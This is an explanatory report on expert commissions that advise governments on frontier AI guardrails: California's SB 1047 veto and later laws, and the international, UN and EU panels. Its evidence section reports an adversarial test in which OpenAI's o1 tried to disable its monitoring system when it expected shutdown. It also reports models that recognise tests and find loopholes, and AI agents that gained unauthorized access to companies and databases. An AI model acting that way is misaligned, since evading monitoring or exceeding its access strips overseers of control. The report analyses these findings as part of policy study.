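# How governments use expert panels to design AI guardrails

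## What these expert commissions are and where they came from

An expert commission on artificial intelligence is a group of specialists whom a government or an international body asks to assess the technology or propose measures for it. The members are mostly computer scientists, lawyers and policy scholars. The commissions cannot make law, so a legislature, a ministry or a governor decides what to do with their advice. Since 2023, the United Nations, the European Union, a group of some 30 governments and the state of California have all used such commissions. Much of their work concerns the most capable AI systems, which might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, or might act beyond the control of the company that runs them.

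California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, received an expert report and signed a narrower law in 2025, and turned to experts again in 2026 after a series of serious incidents.

### Why a government asks experts first

Companies that build advanced AI know far more about it than the officials who might regulate them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Officials also hear confident and contradictory claims from firms, academics and campaigners. The United Nations says it expects its own scientific panel on AI to provide early warning, help in telling hype from reality, and the same information for every member state. SpaceDaily reported that the UN wants the panel to be to AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is to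 global warming.

The harder problem is timing, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Experts cannot resolve the dilemma, but they can tell a government how strong the evidence is for each risk and suggest measures, such as compulsory disclosure, that will produce better evidence later.

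Commissions are also politically useful. They let a governor reject a particular bill without opposing regulation altogether, and they lend authority to whatever law comes next. But they also cause delay. Almost nine months passed between California's veto and the final expert report, and AI capabilities kept advancing. In that time, Bommasani and colleagues recount, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic, another leading developer, added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

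### Some terms

A foundation model, which EU law calls a general-purpose AI model, is trained at great cost on a large amount of data and can support many applications. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, can help a student with an essay, write code for a programmer and answer a bank's customers. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. In March 2025 the California group's examples included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since displaced all three, which is one reason it is hard to write the word "frontier" into a statute.

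A guardrail is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Users see some guardrails, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, but not others, such as a legal duty to report accidents.

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. As of February 2025, Anthropic's framework called for stricter protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

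Non-statutory measures are advice, principles, standards or promises that carry no legal penalty of their own. Binding regulation has legal force, and a public authority or a court can enforce it. In AI, the same document can move from one category to the other. Most developers first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, according to a California Assembly analysis.

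### The bill that started it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed most duties on developers of "covered models", meaning models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also counted versions made by further training a covered model, if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

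The aim was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other comparably serious harms counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

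Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's attorney general the full text on request. "Full shutdown" meant that the developer would stop training and running the model and every derivative it controlled. This did not include copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves.

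Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and could not have retaliated against employees who took concerns to the state.

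The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" and left courts to judge whether they had, partly by comparing a developer's protocol with those of its peers. The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

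With SB 1047, California came close to having a permanent expert body with real power. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety and people from industry and the open-source community. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027, but its regulations could not have taken effect until the board approved them.

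### Who wanted it and who did not

Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. A California Senate committee analysis recorded support from tech companies and labor organizations, and opposition from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations. OpenAI and Meta objected. Anthropic, after winning amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign it, while Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

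Scientists were also divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Critics worried most that open-source developers might stop giving models away if they could be liable for what others did with them. Supporters replied that the cost thresholds exempted almost everyone except the largest companies.

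Polls on the bill used different questions and produced conflicting results. A survey for a group allied with the sponsors found 78 percent of American voters in favour, in response to a question about testing for catastrophic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent of its respondents in favour, in response to a question about fines on small startups. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

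### The veto and the request

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were actually developing.

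The complaint about size has some merit. The state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the statute fixed the $100 million floor and adjusted it only for inflation, so no regulation could have covered a cheap model built from scratch for a dangerous purpose. The complaint about settings is weaker. The bill dealt with mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and a model that can help with those is dangerous even if most people use it for routine tasks. It is also hard to see how one law could have met both objections, since the first is a reason to cover more small models and the second is a reason to require less of large ones.

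When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". The bill's co-sponsors, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

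The same day, Newsom's office published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), announcing that he had asked leading experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Three people would lead the work: Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. California therefore got a temporary group that could only advise, instead of a standing board that could block regulations.

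### Three different jobs

Newsom asked experts for recommendations, but other governments have asked for different things. Knowing what a group was asked to do helps in judging its work.

Some groups only assess the science. The leading example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. For instance, it finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities. A testing requirement may therefore be less effective than it seems, but legislators have to work out the remedy themselves. UN News (2026) says the UN panel likewise will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

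The California group's job was to go a step further and recommend policy. Bommasani and colleagues took their account of capabilities and risks largely from the first edition of the international report, then suggested that a state could require companies to publish more, protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, collect reports of harm, and choose thresholds to suit the purpose of each rule. They declined to argue for or against any particular bill, and left politicians to write the clauses and penalties.

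Experts can also draft the detailed rules themselves. The EU's AI Act placed duties on providers of general-purpose models but left open much of what a company should do to meet them. Thirteen independent experts filled that gap with a code of practice, drawing on input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, which gives the drafters' wording a weight that California's recommendations never had. It also makes the job less purely scientific, since somebody has to decide how much testing is enough, and evidence alone seldom settles that.

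### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 6 September 2023: Newsom orders California's agencies to study the uses and risks of generative AI.
- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commission the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition appears in January 2025.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and turns to Li, Cuéllar and Chayes.
- 17 June 2025: The California group publishes its final report, after a public draft in March.
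- 10 July 2025: The European Commission receives the finished code of practice. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August; the European Commission can enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.
- 26 August 2025: The UN creates its scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members begin three-year terms on 12 February 2026, as Minkara notes.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which builds on the California report and takes effect in 2026.
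- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- 1 July 2026: The UN panel releases a preliminary report. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.
- September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, bodies that assess AI models for risk. On 18 September, after AI agents had hacked several companies, he issues the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which calls for new recommendations developed with national experts. The order revives parts of the bill he had vetoed, as reported in LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).
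- 18 November 2026: Newsom releases the resulting recommendations. They include mandatory safety standards and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, reports Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

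## Setting the question and choosing the experts

### The question

A commission's answer depends heavily on what the government asked. Newsom's 2024 request to Li, Cuéllar and Chayes was broad. Their progress report that December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024), listed no excluded topics, so they still had to set the scope themselves. The group left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and many kinds of misuse, in line with what Bommasani and colleagues call its "understanding" of the governor's request. Some commenters on the draft still found the remit unclear.

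Two years later Newsom asked about particular measures. In Executive Order N-9-26, the Governor of California told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and report on whether changes to the law would be feasible and effective. He listed four:

- making large frontier developers host independent verification organizations in their labs, for periodic audits and evaluations
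- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable safety incident to include a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a model

Specific questions produce answers that a legislature can use and make it harder for experts to avoid a difficult choice, but they also assume a remedy. The press release *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduced four advisers five days after Newsom signed the order, and its full headline promised progress towards a kill switch. If the advisers had concluded that no reliable switch was possible, they would have had to contradict the governor in public. Newsom did ask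 for advice on "at least" the four changes, so the agency could add others. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

Experts sometimes change the question themselves. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. A minister who reads only the newer edition might wrongly conclude that the experts no longer worry about bias.

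### The power to act on the answer

Bengio's group and the UN panel do not recommend policy, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily accept the same findings. China, for example, is among the countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 international report, though the published list does not include the United States. But a government that has to write a law also needs policy recommendations, which both California groups could make.

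The EU's scientific panel has a formal role in enforcing the AI Act. It can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk, even if the model falls below the law's numerical thresholds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. At least a simple majority of members, currently 31 of 60, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act, for instance by demanding information from the developer, or to close the case.

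The panel can also seek a company's documents. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, needs the support of a third of the panel and must show that the work cannot proceed without the documents. The AI Office can refuse, but it must give reasons. The experts can force officials to look at a model, but they cannot restrict it themselves. On 9 October 2026, the European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement.

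### The deadline

California's first group used the three months between its draft and its final report to add new evidence of risk. The 2026 process was much faster. The order gave the agency 59 days, until 16 November. Newsom named the advisers on 23 September, so they had 54 days.

Two months is probably enough to judge amendments to an existing law, but it would have been very little time for the first group, which had no statute to amend and had to survey the whole field. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced. The UN's AI panel works to an annual schedule instead. It first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report less than four months later, so it had far less time for outside review than the IPCC does.

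### Who appoints, and how many

Newsom chose the leaders of both California groups himself. This is quick and makes the governor answerable for the choice, but the experts then owe their places to a politician with a stake in the result. Li, for example, had opposed the bill that Newsom had just vetoed.

The United Nations held an open competition to choose its panel members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) required members to serve in a personal capacity and allowed no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them.

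The EU also made a public call for experts, but the European Commission appointed them. It had to include one to three nationals of each participating European country, if suitable people applied, and reserve four-fifths of the places for Europeans. It appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

A small group can agree on a text in weeks but will lack some expertise. The biographies in the governor's announcement of the four people who advised California in 2026 don't mention building or testing frontier models, although the governor did promise that they would consult technical researchers. A panel of 40 or 60 can cover more subjects and countries, but its members cannot all draft together. The EU deals with this by assigning a rapporteur and two contributors to a task.

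Even large panels can draw on the same people. Bengio reviewed California's 2025 draft, chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed the same draft and advised the state in 2026. The California report's two lead writers also helped write the 2026 international report. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people know this field well, but a government should not treat agreement among these bodies as independent confirmation.

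### Conflicts of interest

Industry funds much of AI research, so many of the best-qualified candidates have worked for an AI company or received funding from one. A commissioner can exclude these candidates, admit them and publish their interests, or consult them without giving them a vote.

The EU has the strictest rule. During their two-year terms, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant facts about close family. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. Companies can still give their views through a separate Advisory Forum.

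Members of the UN's AI panel may work in industry, but they must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and throughout their term. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, doubts that this is enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

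The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a compromise, with a main committee that had no direct ties to industry or government, and separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. Working groups could have included up to three specialists with industry ties. This seems the best arrangement where qualified independent candidates are available, because companies can share what only they know about their models without voting on the conclusions.

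### Who writes, and who comments

All 23 people credited with producing California's 2025 report came from the co-leads' institutions: Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. Another 24 named experts reviewed the draft. The group published the draft online on 18 March 2025 and accepted public comments until 8 April. It received more than 60, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society.

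The final version more strongly criticized rules based only on computing power, discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and clarified that a proposed legal "safe harbor" was for outside researchers, not AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues summarized the critical comments, including ones they rejected, but did not say who made them, so readers cannot tell from the report which changes companies wanted.

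In 2026 a state agency wrote the recommendations after consulting the four advisers and California's Office of Emergency Services. Officials know the existing statutes and will have to run whatever system follows, so they may write more practical proposals than academics would. But outsiders cannot easily tell which proposals the advisers supported, and the executive order did not provide for public comment on a draft.

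Newsom did have another source of public opinion in Engaged California, the state's online consultation. It reported in October 2026 that residents most wanted accountability from AI companies for harm they cause, protection from AI's demands on resources, and rules on where and how people can use AI safely, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). A consultation like this can show a government what people care about, but it cannot replace comments on a particular text, in which an engineer might explain why a proposed shutdown rule would fail.

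Government nominees give technical feedback on the international report, but a separate team of more than 30 writers has full discretion over its content. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 30 civil society organizations also reviewed the 2026 draft.

| Commission | Experts | Who chose them | Task and powers | Who writes | Rules on interests | Outside comment | Timetable |
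|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024–25 | 3 co-leads and 20 other contributors | Governor chose the co-leads | Policy principles; backed no bill | Academics and policy scholars | Report lists affiliations | 24 named reviewers; over 60 public responses | Nearly 9 months |
| California, 2026 | 4 advisers | Governor | Advice on four set questions and other changes to state law | State agency | None in the executive order | No comment period in the order | 59 days |
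| *International AI Safety Report* | 96 for the first edition; over 100 for 2026 | Chair leads the writers; over 30 countries and organizations nominate advisers | Scientific assessment; no policy recommendations | Independent team of over 30 | Report lists affiliations | Scientific, industry and civil society reviewers | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 members | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Assessment of non-military AI; no policy prescriptions | Panel members | Continuing disclosure; at most two members per affiliation | Informal consultation with outside experts | Annual report; three-year terms |
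| EU scientific panel | 60 members | European Commission, after an open call | Advice on enforcement; qualified alerts | Rapporteur and two contributors for a task | No jobs with AI providers; public declarations | Public record of any hearings | Two-year terms |

### Was California's first group too close to industry?

When the draft appeared in March 2025, Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that it mostly urged the state to wait and see. Stein warned against "sitting on our hands because industry is uncomfortable with regulation" and asked for recommendations that legislators could act on, Local News Matters reported. The outlet also reported that Li had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud and that a technology trade association had praised the draft.

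Other reactions make it hard to argue that the draft favored industry. Scott Wiener, whose bill Newsom had vetoed, praised it and began considering which parts to put into SB 53. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed the vetoed bill, wanted more specific proposals but thought the draft was progress. Some respondents called the group's comparisons with tobacco and fossil fuel companies unfair to AI developers, whom they considered more cooperative. Stein's complaint about vagueness is stronger than any suggestion of industry capture, since the final report still left the hardest choices to legislators.

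A different concern arose later, when one of the report's three leaders went to work for a company that the resulting law regulates, within 14 months of the report. In January 2026, while still president of Carnegie, Cuéllar joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to help Anthropic keep to its public-benefit mission (Anthropic, 2026). In August he became Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and its relations with governments, according to Anthropic and the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026).

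In November 2026 Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which advises on how California should implement that law. Its notes on contributors disclose that Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic and that Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, had moved to OpenAI. (Ball was not one of the California group's listed contributors.) Two other writers had gone to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that helped with the state's 2026 recommendations.

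None of this proves that anyone softened their advice. Cuéllar's first Anthropic appointment came seven months after the California report, and according to the Carnegie notes, both men had finished their work before they moved. Companies also need people who understand regulation. But an expert who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to avoid offending it, and declarations of current interests won't reveal that hope. The EU bans members from working for AI providers, but only during their terms. A government that wants more protection could ask experts to accept a waiting period before they join a company their advice affects, although some good candidates would refuse to serve under that condition.

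### Science and politics at the United Nations

Governments are more likely to use findings from a body in which they feel represented, but scientists lose credibility if governments can edit the findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lets governments help set the questions and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in the result but also lets them delay or weaken it.

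Oweke recounts that when countries negotiated the AI panel, developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries refused any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Almost everyone wanted protection from large technology companies. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would settle its own rules of procedure.

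The panel's members were formally independent, but their appointment was still politically contested. In February 2026, the United States forced a recorded vote on the members, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

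The panel has no power to regulate anything, so its defenders can easily answer the charge of overreach. The United States also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently, the Inquirer reported. This answer is weaker because the review was not independent of the UN. One of the three bodies, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, also coordinates the panel's secretariat.

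The panel's funding is another problem. An article in Tech Policy Press noted that the panel's preliminary report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and argued that the panel should explain how it manages members' interests and settles disagreements. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The UN says that its officials do not review or approve the panel's findings, and that members disclose their interests. This helps address the fear of political editing, but disclosure alone does not determine who steps aside when a conflict arises. In February, Britain had asked members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling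 disagreement, which would be an easy first step.

### Neutral wording and human responsibility

A panel can also take sides unintentionally through how it defines AI, as Salvaggio (2026) argues the UN panel did in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". The UN panel's preliminary report instead describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording makes AI seem to arise on its own, and that policies which adopt it may overlook the people who design, train and release the systems.

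There are good replies to this criticism. The OECD itself dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the EU's AI Act also omits the phrase but still places legal duties on companies. A definition needs to identify a technology, and a law can assign responsibility in other provisions. The panel also wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval. Salvaggio also links the wording to Bengio's concern about AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect, but the definition is the consensus of 40 people.

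The criticism is more useful as advice about drafting. "The model leaked the data" may describe an incident accurately, but a legislator also needs to know who gave the model access to the data, who tested the model and who could have stopped the leak. A panel can supply those facts without recommending penalties.

### Questions for judging a panel

Some of these can be answered on the day a government announces a panel, and others only after it reports.

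- What exactly did the government ask, and had it already announced the answer it wanted?
- Which subjects did the experts leave out, and did they or the government make that choice?
- Could the panel have told the government that its preferred measure would not work?
- Who chose the members, from what pool, and how many of them have already written the other reports that the panel cites?
- Who pays the members and the staff, and how much?
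- Do members with a financial interest step aside, or do they only declare it? What may they do when their terms end?
- Who wrote the final text? If officials did, have the experts said publicly whether they agree with it?
- Did outsiders see a draft early enough to change it, and can readers see what changed and at whose request?
- Does the panel explain how it weighed conflicting evidence, and does it publish dissent?
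- Does the government have to respond by a fixed date, or can it ignore the advice?

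## Weighing evidence about harms that may not have happened yet

Even an independent panel has to decide how much proof to require. The evidence dilemma arises because companies can release a more capable model within months, while researchers need longer to learn what people do with it and who gets hurt.

Reviews of the science also go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) needed an added note about o3, a model whose test results OpenAI announced after writing ended on 5 December 2024. The model made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach.

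If a government regulates a danger that turns out to be imaginary, it wastes money and may keep useful products off the market, but a legislature can repeal the rule. Ignoring a real danger may do harm that no later rule can undo. For instance, nobody can recall an open-weight model once the developer has published its trained parameters for download. This difference is a good reason to act early against severe and irreversible harms, though a badly chosen rule may do nothing about the danger and still be hard to remove.

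Governments also have to choose who bears the burden of proof. Some schemes Bengio describes let a developer continue until evidence of danger triggers a safeguard, while others require the developer to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. If the tests are unreliable, the first approach will let some dangerous models through, and the second will hold back some harmless ones.

### What counts as evidence

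Medical researchers can test a drug in a randomized trial, but nobody can test a new AI model's effects on a whole society that way, and the science of testing models is young. Bommasani and colleagues therefore defined evidence broadly in the California report, to include historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make models misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. But physicists can base that prediction on a well-tested theory. AI has no equivalent, and developers cannot always predict what a new model will do before they train it.

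Observed harm is the most persuasive evidence, but it is hard to count. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Yet Bengio and colleagues found no comprehensive statistics on harm from fake content, partly because embarrassed victims stay silent. It is also hard to infer causes from incident counts. Recorded cyberattacks may be rising because attackers use AI, or because defenders have become better at detecting attacks.

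Expert bodies can describe the same harm differently. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. In July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) linked chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Both can be true, because a link need not be causal, but a legislator who read only one could easily get the wrong impression.

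Experiments are better at identifying causes. In one, people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, and by 9 points after talking to another person. But answering trivia for a study is not much like deciding how to vote. The problem is worse in weapons research, because laws and treaties restrict what volunteers may make. So researchers substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and hope the results carry over.

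Adversarial tests, in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour, can prove that a model is capable of a particular behaviour. In a test cited by Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring system 5 percent of the time after researchers led it to expect a shutdown. The researchers had designed the situation to tempt the model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would do this in ordinary use. A test that finds no bad behaviour can also mislead, because some models can tell when someone is testing them.

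Researchers can model events that nobody has seen. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but they could rely on the physics of the atmosphere. For AI, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. A government can use these scenarios to check whether a law would still work if progress sped up, but not to learn how likely faster progress is.

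Expert judgment fills gaps in other evidence. It is fairly reliable on narrow questions, such as whether a laboratory procedure would work, but much less reliable on the chance of a catastrophe. Some experts think loss of control over AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities. Averaging their estimates would hide this disagreement, so a panel would do better to ask why the experts disagree and what observation would change their minds.

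### Which risks have moved

In the 2025 edition of the international report, Bengio called several harms "already well established": scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. He wrote that evidence was "gradually emerging" for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. The 2026 edition does not repeat these lists, but the two editions can still be compared.

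| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake sexual images | Well established; no reliable statistics | Well documented; fakes are harder to spot; still no reliable statistics | Stronger evidence of harm, but not of its extent |
| Cyberattacks | States were exploring AI; models could do low- and medium-complexity tasks | Strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI; overall effect uncertain | Real-world use now established |
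| Biological weapons | One company raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices | More evidence of ability; real-world effect unclear |
| Loss of control | Current systems lacked the abilities | They still did, but more often recognized tests and found loopholes | Early warning signs in laboratories |
| Jobs | Many people could lose current jobs; new jobs might offset this | No effect on total employment; weaker demand for early-career workers in some fields | Some early data |
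| Bias and privacy | Well established | Outside the report's narrower scope | No evidence that the risks fell |

Evidence of harm grew most for cyberattacks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people. By November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A panel that graded this risk in February would have needed to regrade it before the end of the year.

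The evidence on biological weapons grew mainly because models did better on tests and companies became less sure that their models were safe. When a company says it "could not rule out" that its model would give dangerous help, it is describing its own uncertainty. That uncertainty may justify a precaution, but a panel should not record it as proof that the model gives such help.

### Marginal risk

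Much of what a chatbot can explain about pathogens is already online. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but that result alone does not show how much the model would help a novice.

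Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a certain weapon takes four steps, and that a novice with a search engine has a 10 percent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose an AI model raises the chance of completing one step to 25 percent. The marginal risk at that step is 15 percentage points, but the chance of making the weapon rises only to 2.5 in 10,000, because the other three steps are just as hard as before.

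Even this small increase could matter. If 1,000 people tried and each success killed 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths would rise from 1,000 to 2,500. If the model helped equally with all four steps, the chance of success would be about 39 in 10,000, nearly forty times the original figure. Researchers who study only one step cannot tell which case they are in. Bengio and colleagues note a related weakness in real evaluations, which generally test one tool at a time even though an attacker might combine several.

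The reviewed studies gave mixed results. Earlier ones found little or no benefit over using the internet alone, but they had few participants and tested now-outdated models. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to stand in for the work of acquiring a biological weapon.

If a regulator compares each new model only with the previous one, every increase in risk may look small even when the total is large. Comparing each model with a search engine avoids this. But a regulator deciding whether to hold back a model should also consider what people can already do with downloadable models, since delaying one product won't help much if an equally dangerous one is freely available.

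### Six comparisons from history

Bommasani and colleagues looked to older technologies for lessons about acting under uncertainty. They chose three cases in which governments or companies handled risks badly (internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels) and three in which regulation worked.

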